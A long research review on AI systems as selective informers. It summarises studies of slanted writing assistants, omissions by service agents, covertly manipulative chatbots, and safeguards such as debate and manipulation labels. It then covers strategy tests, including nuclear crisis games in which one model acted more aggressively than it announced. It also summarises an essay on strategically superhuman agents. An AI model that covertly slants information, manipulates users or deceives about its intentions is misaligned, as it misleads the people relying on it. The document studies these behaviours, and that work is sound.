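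In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The model had hidden instructions to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side.

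People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side in their posts. Some of this was laziness, because the slant had more effect on people who finished quickly. But the slant also affected people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences, and participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without help.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether social media is good for society. About 35% of the control group said yes, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media. The effects were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

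Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. More than half of this second group still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The researchers estimated these prior views from what people remembered after the task, because asking people beforehand might have committed them to an answer. The assistant slightly shifted those memories, which makes the division into two groups less reliable.

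The experiment tested one short session with a strongly slanted model, on one topic about which few people have fixed opinions. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025; published in Science Advances in March 2026) followed up with more topics and more people, 2,582 across two experiments. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion.

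About three-quarters of users called the slanted suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American that warnings before or after the task didn't reduce the effect.

It isn't clear why this works. New arguments don't seem to fully explain it, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the suggestions' content had a weaker effect when shown as ordinary text. In the 2023 study, the slant also appeared from the first sentence, whereas the effect of new arguments should build up as people write. Jakesch and colleagues suspect that people partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. Or each suggestion may interrupt a person's train of thought and make her consider the assistant's point instead of the one she was about to make. An assistant that drafts the minister's speech on the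 port might influence her in the same way, even if it has never briefed her on the lease.

### Facts that service agents don't pass on

Companies increasingly use AI agents to handle returns, bookings and complaints. The agent is an informer because it can read the company's rules and database, while the customer can't. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh et al., 2026) studies what such agents leave out. It counts information as relevant to a decision if the user probably lacks it and it would change or enable her next step. The paper divides this information into five categories, which apply equally to the minister.

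| Category | What the agent should pass on | In the port case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State correction | That something the user has said is false | The minister says the current lease ends this year; it ends in three |
| Option | The choices she has | She could offer ten years instead of thirty |
| Constraint | Rules and limits she probably doesn't know | Parliament must approve any lease longer than twenty years |
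| Consequence | What will follow from her choice, including costs and anything irreversible | Ending the lease early costs a year's revenue |
| Proactive retrieval | Useful facts the agent has looked up without being asked | The company is in a legal dispute at another port |

In one test, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The company's system could only cancel whole orders. One agent told her this, and she decided to keep the order. Another agent, which had to write private notes before each step, told her nothing inaccurate but didn't mention the rule. It asked her to confirm the cancellation, and she did.

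GPT-4.1, a language model, played the customers in these tests. It also marked which categories each reply contained, and had to quote the exact words that justified each mark. Its marks were very consistent when it repeated the job, although that doesn't prove they were right.

The researchers tested whether the missing facts mattered, using 214 pairs of conversations. In each pair, an agent with private notes had failed at a task and an agent without them had succeeded at it. The researchers rewrote the failed agent's last message before a decision and let the conversation continue.

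| What the researchers added | First action corrected | Whole task rescued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer wording with no new facts | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| Content from the agent's own private notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| The facts missing from the failed reply | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning from a successful run by an agent with notes | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Adding the missing facts nearly doubled the share of first actions that the agent got right, compared with adding padding. (Padding probably had some effect because it gave the agent another try.) But adding the facts led the agent to complete hardly any more of the failed tasks than padding did, so omissions seem to explain only a modest part of these failures. The facts most often missing were corrections of the customer's mistakes and constraints on what she could do, while options were missing least often.

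These numbers don't measure how often agents in general leave out something important, because Li, Oh and colleagues examined failed conversations that had a successful counterpart. Their comparison would miss an omission that did no visible harm or that both agents made. The customer also never found out what she hadn't been told, so real companies can't use complaints to learn how often agents omit things.

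### Poor judgment or a hidden interest

The agents probably often failed to recognise which fact mattered, rather than hiding it on purpose. Nothing in these tests gave them a reason to hide it from the customer. If they had been writing the crucial fact in their private notes and then withholding it, adding the notes to the reply should have helped a lot, but it helped no more than adding padding. A short instruction to disclose more also improved most of the results, as one would expect if the problem was poor judgment.

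If the company earned money from cancellation fees, an agent acting in its interest could send the customer with the garden hose exactly the same polite request to confirm. Researchers therefore need a pattern across many cases, rather than a single omission, to tell why the agent left something out.

A researcher can separate the two by keeping the file and the question the same and changing only who gains. Suppose an assistant briefs the minister 200 times under neutral instructions and leaves out the auditor's letter 40 times. In another 200 briefings, its instructions mention that the supplier earns a commission if she signs, and it leaves out the letter 80 times. The commission explains the extra 40 omissions, and the rest reflect poor judgment, or at least something unrelated to the commission. As a check, the researcher could promise the commission for rejecting the lease instead.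 If the assistant then starts to include the auditor's letter and drop the revenue forecast, it is selecting evidence to favor whichever decision earns the commission.

Experiments on sponsored advice need to measure what customers choose as well as what the adviser leaves out, because an omission does harm only if it changes the choice. A good experiment would give people real money and a choice in which one option is clearly better for them, such as two insurance policies with the same cover at different prices. The researchers could then count the omitted facts and the money customers lost. A satisfaction survey wouldn't be a reliable substitute, since people in the co-writing studies mostly thought their slanted assistants were balanced.

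Other experiments show that an operator can easily get a model to promote one side. In the co-writing study, this took a sentence or two of hidden instructions, and in Google DeepMind's study the model pursued a covert goal through whole conversations. Neither experiment counted the relevant facts that the model could have given but left out. Still, a model that promotes one side for an operator probably wouldn't reliably volunteer the other side's best facts.

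### Comparing the sizes of the effects

Comparing these numbers with those for chatbots doesn't show that argument is stronger than selection, because the experiments used different scales and subjects. In the contests with human experts, the AI moved listeners by 12.9 points out of 100, while a week of changes to a feed moved warmth towards the other party by about 2. Opinions about rail policy are probably easier to change than feelings about a rival party.

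Rescaling the effects allows a fair comparison only if people use the two scales in the same way. The writing assistants' effect of half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the scale's length, or about 12 points out of 100, which is close to the chatbot's 12.9. Standard deviations are a better common unit, but they depend on how much people's answers varied in each study. The chatbot's effect would be 0.52 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 25 points, and 0.37 if it was 35.

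The amount of slant also differs. The chatbots argued for one side throughout. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the feed by less than three percentage points, and people's views still shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. An assistant that picks ten documents from 1,000 can make all ten favour one side. The effect may not grow in proportion to the slant, since people may become suspicious or may already have heard most of the arguments, but the feed experiments provide little evidence of how much a fully slanted selection could change people's views.

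A fair comparison between selecting facts and arguing from them would use the same issue, set of facts and final question. Some people would read a slanted selection, and others would talk to a chatbot that used the same facts. Google DeepMind's comparison of cards with conversations came fairly close, and its mixed results suggest that the advantage of arguing depends a good deal on the subject.

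### Months with one trusted assistant

The longest of these experiments lasted about seven weeks, and the co-writing sessions lasted minutes. X users could also get news elsewhere. The minister's situation differs in almost every way that seems likely to matter. She relies on one assistant for the whole file, uses it every day, has found it accurate whenever she has checked, and makes decisions she can't easily reverse.

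Nobody can work out the long-run effect from the short-run ones. Small shifts might add up, as the work on multiple exposures suggests, and the minister might add to them if she keeps asking for more from the sources she already knows. The effect might also level off after a few weeks, or events might correct it, for example if the dockers strike after a month of reassuring briefings. She would discover a wrong forecast about a strike fairly soon, but she might never realise that she could have got better terms on a lease.

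A direct test would be expensive. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups, all using an assistant for months, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The test would also be hard to justify if the decisions were real. After the 2023 co-writing study, the researchers wrote to participants to explain the slant and linked to balanced information. That is a reasonable remedy for a short post about social media, but it wouldn't help someone who had already signed a contract.

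Researchers could use invented files instead. Civil servants or students could run a fictional ministry for three months, with an assistant that selects material evenly for half of them and favours one side for the rest. The researchers would compare the two groups' decisions, then give everyone a balanced assistant to see whether the group that had received slanted selections recovered. The stakes would be artificial, but the experiment would study accumulated trust, repeated selection and actual choices together.

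The companies that run popular assistants could measure the effect much more easily. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a company could find 1,100 users for each group within minutes. It would need to change only one standing instruction, and the users probably wouldn't notice.

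## Trials of safeguards against a one-sided informer

Few people in the experiments on selection noticed that an AI was slanting what they saw, so advice to be careful probably won't protect them. Researchers have tried adding a second adviser who argues the other side, labelling manipulation as it happens, training models to treat both sides alike, and teaching a system when extra information helps people. None of these trials gave people a large file and an assistant that quietly left things out, so applying the results to the minister takes some guesswork.

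### Adding an adviser who argues the other side

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people and AI models to act as judges, choosing between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. In one version, an AI that had read the story argued for an answer the researchers assigned, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. In the debate version, two copies of the AI argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both versions had the same 900-word limit. The AIs that had read the story could quote it, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text.

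Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no adviser. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. A judge who always believed the single adviser would have scored 50%, so the AI judges gained very little from questioning it.

When a single adviser misled human judges, it was usually because the judges had failed to get the key quotations out of it. The minister has the same problem, because she doesn't know which document to ask for. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has a reason to produce the missing quotation, much as the theory of competing informers predicts. The judge then has a specific claim to check, which she wouldn't have if the quotation had simply been left out. Most of the remaining mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing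 poor quotations.

In the experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by having them draft several versions of each argument and send the one that another model rated most convincing. As the advisers became more persuasive, judges with a single adviser became less accurate, while judges of debates became more accurate because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than their opponent. A persuasive AI therefore seems much safer with an equally persuasive opponent, at least for questions that a text can settle.

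### When the advantage shrinks

People had little reason to hold opinions about those stories. Later experiments used topics about which many people start with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic airliners. About half of the participants in that study began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows how often human judges were right.

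| Experiment | No advice, or before it | One assigned adviser | Two opposing advisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream views | 63% and 64% | 56% | 71% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

(Where the "No advice, or before it" column has two figures, they are the starting points of the single-adviser group and the debate group, in that order.)

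In the COVID-19 experiment, the single adviser made people with mainstream views less accurate than they had been on their own. Debate had a smaller advantage among people sceptical of the scientific consensus.

The newest result, from Carro and colleagues' experiment, is weaker than it looks. The debate group started at 41% correct, so a debate that only left people unsure would have moved them towards 50%. The percentages imply that the group had 92 people, and a score of 58% in a group that size is compatible with a true rate of about 47%. In a related experiment, people got 63% right after reading a debate, which makes a real gain more likely, but discussing the debate with others added nothing. When the researchers instead combined people's separate answers in a vote that gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. The minister might do better to have several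 civil servants read a debate and vote than to hold a meeting about it.

The gain was probably smaller partly because Carro and colleagues' debaters had no hidden text to quote. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. The port file meets this condition, since software can easily check a quotation against 1,000 documents.

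AI judges benefit less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, reading debates raised the accuracy of the model GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In that study, judges saw a programming problem or logic puzzle and a stronger model's answer, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer. For three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after the critic had spoken. Five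 pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the danger is plausible for people too, since a minister with two advisers might stop reading the documents.

Having two advisers may matter more than having them argue with each other. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges did about as well. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, describes earlier work in which two advisers made opposite cases separately. This came closer to matching debate than the other alternatives tested in that work. A short, independent critique of each briefing might therefore give the minister most of the benefit with much less reading.

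The debaters in the story and technology experiments were copies of one model, so she may not need a different supplier to get real opposition. But those copies did what the researchers asked, and copies that were all biased towards the lease might not. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### Labelling manipulation during a conversation

Warnings before or after a task didn't protect people from slanted writing suggestions. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested labels that appear during the conversation. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from an AI on a subject such as managing money. The AI had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging them towards risky investments. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window and the rest used the DISARM interface.

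After the AI's third reply, DISARM interrupts with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be influencing the user, and which hidden incentive it may serve. A summary shows the number of manipulative replies so far.

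People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the AI was promoting. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They simply carried on with the conversation in 41% of their messages, argued with the substance of the advice in 28%, and tried to redirect the AI, for example by asking for other options, in 24%. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues think the labels led people to read the replies as attempts to influence them, though the experiment can't show which part of the interface reduced the AI's influence.

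Trust in the AI also fell. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the ordinary window rated its good intentions at 5.0, and people with DISARM rated them at 3.5. The DISARM group also thought the AI less ethical, reliable and capable. Their intention to act on its advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics, so some people may follow advice from a source they distrust.

This distrust was deserved, but trust in AI assistants generally also fell in both groups. The researchers measured it after telling everyone that the AI had been manipulating them, so the labels can't explain the whole drop. Of the four general attitudes, only the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people with DISARM.

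Every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the study doesn't show whether the labels help people tell good advice from bad. A notice that "this chatbot could be manipulative" might make people ignore an honest adviser too. To find out, researchers would need a group that talked to an honest AI and saw a few mistaken labels.

Accurate labels are also hard to produce. The AI in this study planned each reply before writing it, and DISARM took the tactic and the incentive directly from that plan. An operator with something to hide wouldn't share the plan. The researchers also tried using an AI classifier to identify tactics from the text alone. Its agreement with two human readers was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two readers agreed only moderately with each other.

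Selection would be even harder to label, because DISARM highlights phrases and an omission leaves nothing to highlight. Disclosing incentives might work better for selection. If the minister read "This assistant has an instruction to promote foreign investment", she would know which kind of document to look for, though not what was missing.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to change the model instead of the reader. They began with a catalogue of 38 ways in which an answer can favour a political side while looking objective. Five of these concern the selection of information:

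- giving only the facts that support one story
- leaving out the background needed to understand an event
- dwelling on one side's successes or the other's failures
- presenting a group's most extreme members as typical
- stressing the harms that some groups suffer and playing down similar harms to others

Other entries also describe choices an informer makes, such as burying a point mid-paragraph or relying on sources from one side.

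Any single answer of this kind is easy to defend, but the bias shows up when a researcher swaps the political side of the request and compares the two answers. Phan and colleagues drew up 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the American left and the other with the right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They made the same requests about both subjects, such as "Argue that gun control is wrong", for a total of 1,000 pairs of requests. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-part critique of Christianity but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam, and offered a narrower critique of particular practices instead.

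Another language model then scored each pair for even treatment in tone and framing, and each answer for helpfulness. A model could score well on even treatment by hedging about everything, or on helpfulness by writing propaganda for whoever asked, so it has to do well on both.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, by generating a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each subject and rewarding the model for useful answers that fell midway between the two. On a separate set of prompts, they rewarded it for being directly helpful. After training on roughly 1,000 prompts, its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for even treatment and from 51.6% to 95.1% for helpfulness. The best of the leading companies' models scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On a test other researchers had designed to measure whether models help both sides equally, the trained model's score rose from 82% to 98%.

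Instructions alone were less effective. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the instruction on even-handedness published by Anthropic, its developer, raised even treatment from 39% to 51% but cut helpfulness from 64% to 52%, which suggests that the model mostly became more cautious.

The method depends on someone deciding what counts as a fair pair and where the middle lies. Pairing Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan seems reasonable, but it's less obvious that empathy and logic are political opposites. If the left-leaning sample answers are milder than the right-leaning ones, the model learns a slanted middle. The two sides of a dispute also don't always deserve equal treatment, and the catalogue lists false balance as a form of bias. If 700 documents favour the port lease and 300 oppose it, a briefing with five from each side would misrepresent the file.

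The scoring model also had only the two answers, with no list of everything each could have included. It could detect that one side got ten criticisms and the other four, but it would probably miss a fact that both answers left out. Phan and colleagues measured the answers but didn't test whether readers' opinions moved less. The swap could still work for the port in the same way as changing who earns a commission. An auditor could make the company foreign in one version of the file and domestic in the other.

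### Learning when to show information

Giacchetta and colleagues' system decides when to show people extra information. It addresses a different problem, which is that information can make decisions worse, so an informer that passes on everything isn't always the best one. In their records of people sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent, showing a model's prediction every time lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%.

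The value of information is the amount by which showing it reduces the expected error. If *x* is what the person already knows about a case, then

VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

where *r*₀ is the expected error without the extra information and *r*₁ the expected error with it. If people misjudge a certain kind of email 30% of the time without the prediction and 10% with it, the value is 0.20. If their error rate rises from 20% to 25%, the value is −0.05 and the system should keep the prediction to itself.

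The best rule is to show information only when its value is above a threshold. If the system may show information in at most 30% of cases, it should pick the 30% where the information has the highest value, leaving out any where the value is negative. Difficulty is a poor substitute for value, because a person may be very unsure about a case in which the prediction would only confuse her further. On the email records, the learned rule reached about 81% accuracy, while a rule based on difficulty never did better than showing nothing.

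A person can't make the same decision for the first time both with and without the information, so the system estimates the two error rates from different people. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that when these estimates are wrong, the system can do worse than never showing anything, but only by a limited amount.

In a test of the rule, 545 people each judged 20 emails or 20 blurred images. Either the system chose when to show a prediction or people requested one themselves, up to 6 or 14 times. On images, people were right 80% of the time when the system chose and 77% when they chose. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

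The email result may have come from people ignoring advice they hadn't asked for. They followed 85% of the predictions the system showed unasked, compared with 96% when they could request them. If they had adopted every prediction the system showed, their accuracy would have been 85%. This reluctance gives people some protection against a one-sided informer, though a designer might want to overcome it.

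This safeguard is itself an informer, since it chooses what people see. A person who sees no prediction can't tell whether the system withheld it as useless, as harmful or by mistake. The system also needs past cases with known right answers, which exist for fraudulent emails but hardly exist for thirty-year port leases. It only decides whether to show a given piece of information as a whole, while the minister's assistant has to choose ten documents from 1,000, a much harder problem that the method doesn't yet address.

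### What each measure needs

The safeguards need different conditions to work, and for the minister that may matter more than the size of their effects in a laboratory.

| Measure | Knowledge of the full pool | A rival informer | An attentive reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposing advisers | Yes, for both advisers | Yes | Yes, to check their claims |
| DISARM's labels | No, but it needs the informer's own plan | No | Yes |
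| Consistency training | No; paired requests partly stand in for it | No | No |
| Learned disclosure | Yes, with right answers for past cases | No | Only enough to use what appears |

Consistency training requires the least work from the minister, but the supplier has to carry it out, and she may be unable to tell whether the supplier later added an instruction that undid it. She could commission a rival adviser herself. If the adviser reads only the 1,000 documents that her first assistant gathered, it can find the auditor's letter, but it would have to run its own searches to find the reports on lease disputes that the assistant never looked for.

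## Tests of strategic judgment in games, simulations and forecasts

Even if a rival adviser finds the reports that the minister's first assistant missed, someone still has to predict what the dockers and the company will do, and then decide whether to sign. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that this kind of skill is the AI ability that matters most, and calls an agent that is better at it than the best human groups "strategically superhuman".

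The essay names three component skills: predicting the world, especially what people and groups will do; social skill, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions; and planning and gathering resources over years, while changing the plan as circumstances change. An agent with these skills could be bad at many other things, such as solving a Rubik's cube, because it could pay or persuade a person to do them. The essay concludes that AI agents won't threaten humanity's survival before they match humans at strategy, but that the danger will probably follow soon afterwards.

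A commenter objected that people will have AI too, so the best human groups will keep improving and agents might never overtake them. The author accepted this as possible but doubted it, because an agent could use most of the same tools itself, though brain implants would be an exception. The author answered the objection about a small agent on a laptop by saying that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the definition covers what an agent can actually do with its resources. That answers the objection, but it also means that researchers can test only parts of the skill and not the threshold itself, since nobody will put a model in charge of a ministry for ten years.

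### Predicting which ventures will raise money

A fair test of foresight needs events that happened after the model's training data ended, because that data may include the outcomes of earlier events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* used 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter in autumn 2025. The task was to rank them by how much they would raise, and the researchers registered the predictions before the campaigns closed.

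Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the amounts raised so far. Each model judged every pair of projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons, and its ranking came from how often each project won. The 346 managers made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into one crowd ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, so that they couldn't use AI.

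The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1)

where *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual position and *n* is the number of projects. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The typical errors below follow from this formula; a random ranking would typically be wrong by about 12 places.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error, in places | Pairs in the right order | Money found in top five picks |
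| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 | 67% | 50% |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 11 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 | 52% | Under 50% |

The last column compares what a forecaster's five favourites raised with what the five most successful projects raised. By that measure, the managers did about as well as the best models, although their overall ranking was hardly better than chance. One project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total, so picking it mattered far more to this measure than ranking the mediocre projects correctly. Someone investing in five projects would have done better with the managers' picks than with the best investor's.

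The evidence that the models beat ordinary managers at ranking is strong. The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold), and three investors are too few to represent the best human forecasters. Gemini's score probably slightly overstates its ability, because it was the highest of about twenty models. But several GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, and the same models remained among the strongest in a second test with 26 projects.

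The paper also reports that human-AI teams didn't beat the best model, but the people and models in these teams never worked together. The researchers averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, which gave 0.67, as one would expect from mixing a good ranking with a worse one. A person who could see the model's reasons might have known when to overrule it, or might have done so at the wrong times.

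Averaging the two best models gave 0.77, an improvement too small to distinguish from luck. The paper cites Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), who found that the combined predictions of several models rivalled those of elite human groups. So the Kickstarter result isn't the only sign that models forecast well, though it is weak evidence of how today's models would do in a tournament on world affairs.

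Some strategy scholars think tests like this miss the point because good strategy depends on a new theory of what could work, which past data can't supply. The paper concedes that Kickstarter may not require much new theory. The people who backed these projects also didn't react to the forecasts, whereas the dockers might change their plans if they learned that the minister expected a strike. GPT-5 had a role like the informer's in the experiment, because it wrote the 500-word summaries and so chose what everyone would read about each project.

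### Running a battery company for eight years

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new technology brings in the rest. Each year the player enters 14 numbers to set prices, forecast sales and divide a small research budget among possible improvements.

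Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery. The new technology can then grow very quickly, but only if the player has already funded several years of steady research. Spending too much on it too early leaves too little for the established business. A player who badly misses the sales forecasts or loses money three years in a row is fired.

Unlike answers in a quiz, decisions in the simulation limit later ones, because money spent in the first year is no longer available. Feedback also arrives late. Low profits in the second year don't show whether the research was a mistake, because good and bad investments both look like costs at that stage. A player who waits for sales to fall before starting research that takes four years will get the breakthrough just as the game ends. The minister deciding on the port lease must likewise commit years before she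 can see whether trade has grown.

The score is the average of total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, each scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. Allen and McDonald compared the models with 249 MBA students who had played the simulation for the first time.

| Models | Result |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Well below the average student |
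| o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | The four best, in that order, all above the average student |
| o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | Below the average student |
| 13 open models | Generally well below the commercial models |

The newer commercial models tended to make good profits from the established battery and neglect its replacement. GPT-5 stopped research on the new technology "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Some runs ended early because the model lost its job, but the same pattern appeared in an easier version where the model couldn't lose its job.

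Part of the decline may come from how success is scored. The instructions didn't give the models a goal, and profit counts for only a third of the score. A manager with the highest profit and the lowest results on the other two measures would score 0.33, while one who got 60% of the way from the lowest result to the highest on all three would score 0.60. An owner who wanted cash now might reasonably prefer the first manager.

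Allen and McDonald checked this by telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the best models had done with the original instructions. But o3-mini, the original winner, overspent on the new technology and lost its job much earlier. Unclear goals therefore only partly explain the newer models' poor results, and one sentence of instructions can change which model looks like the better strategist.

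The comparison with students is rough. They were taking a course that covered this dilemma, which probably helped them, but they played unsupervised at home and their results didn't count toward a grade.

The business tests give little support to the idea that strategic judgment is one general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at ranking Kickstarter projects, and GPT-5 was close behind, but both ran the battery company worse than the average student. An adviser picked for its forecasting record could still give too little weight to the future when making decisions.

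Using an AI can also make a bad decision look better. Allen and McDonald describe an earlier experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get a difficult business case right. They also finished faster, and evaluators rated the quality of their written recommendations higher.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested models against rivals that tried to predict their next move, which neither business test did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, with options from complete surrender to all-out nuclear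 war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

Twelve of the games had a deadline. The wins below leave out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | In 86% of games |
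| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | In 64% of games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | In 79% of games |

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time while the stakes were low. Once a conflict approached or crossed the nuclear threshold, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 mostly promised restraint and acted with restraint, and the other models took advantage of this when there was no deadline.

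GPT-5.2 could escalate abruptly when a game had a deadline. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just after Gemini had predicted a conventional one. An accident turned the attack into all-out war. In another game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In these games, the models often described the danger in their written assessments and then predicted restraint anyway.

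No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game.

The win rates come from very few games. Claude won 8 of 12, but a player no better than its opponents would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The effect of deadlines is harder to attribute to luck. If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as Claude's would occur about 6% of the time, as would one as lopsided as GPT-5.2's. But each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed, as Payne acknowledges. The briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the bravado may have been role-play.

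A bigger problem with treating wins as a measure of judgment is that a game can end in all-out nuclear war and still have a winner, as happened in two of Gemini's defeats. A real president who won that way would have shown appalling judgment. A high win rate may therefore partly measure a willingness to take risks that a good strategist would refuse.

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful. But he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. RAND's *AI as Strategist* offers what it calls anecdotal evidence from informal exercises, in which even models aware of the risk of escalation could end up trading moves that led towards conflict.

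### When the opponent doesn't wait

Payne set deadlines in turns, so thinking slowly did not put a model at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues made speed matter in their benchmark, STAR. Two models command identical armies on a map of hexagons, and neither can see everything the other is doing. STAR has a turn-based version, in which the models can think for as long as they like, and a real-time version, in which the battle continues while they think.

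| Model | Turn-based games won | Real-time games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81% | 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |

The opponents differed between the two versions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the order clearly changed. The two Qwen models are variants of the same system. The variant that reasons at length before acting took 95 actions per game, while the quicker one took 492.

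With time to think, the best models showed some tactical skill. Kimi-K2-Thinking had three units attack one valuable enemy together and ignore closer, less dangerous ones. DeepSeek pulled badly injured archers back and moved infantry forward to protect them. In real-time play, a good plan was often out of date by the time the model finished it.

Speed depends on the computers as well as the model. Li and colleagues attribute part of GLM-4.6's success to the efficient systems that ran it. Faster hardware could therefore let a slow model make strategic decisions quickly without any change to the model itself, so a poor real-time result isn't much reassurance about how the same model will perform next year.

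Two-sided contests leave out alliances, which matter a great deal in politics. Meta's CICERO, the best-known early system to deal with alliances, played Diplomacy in 2022, a board game in which players negotiate in private before everyone moves at once. According to Payne, research on language models in Diplomacy shows impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive.

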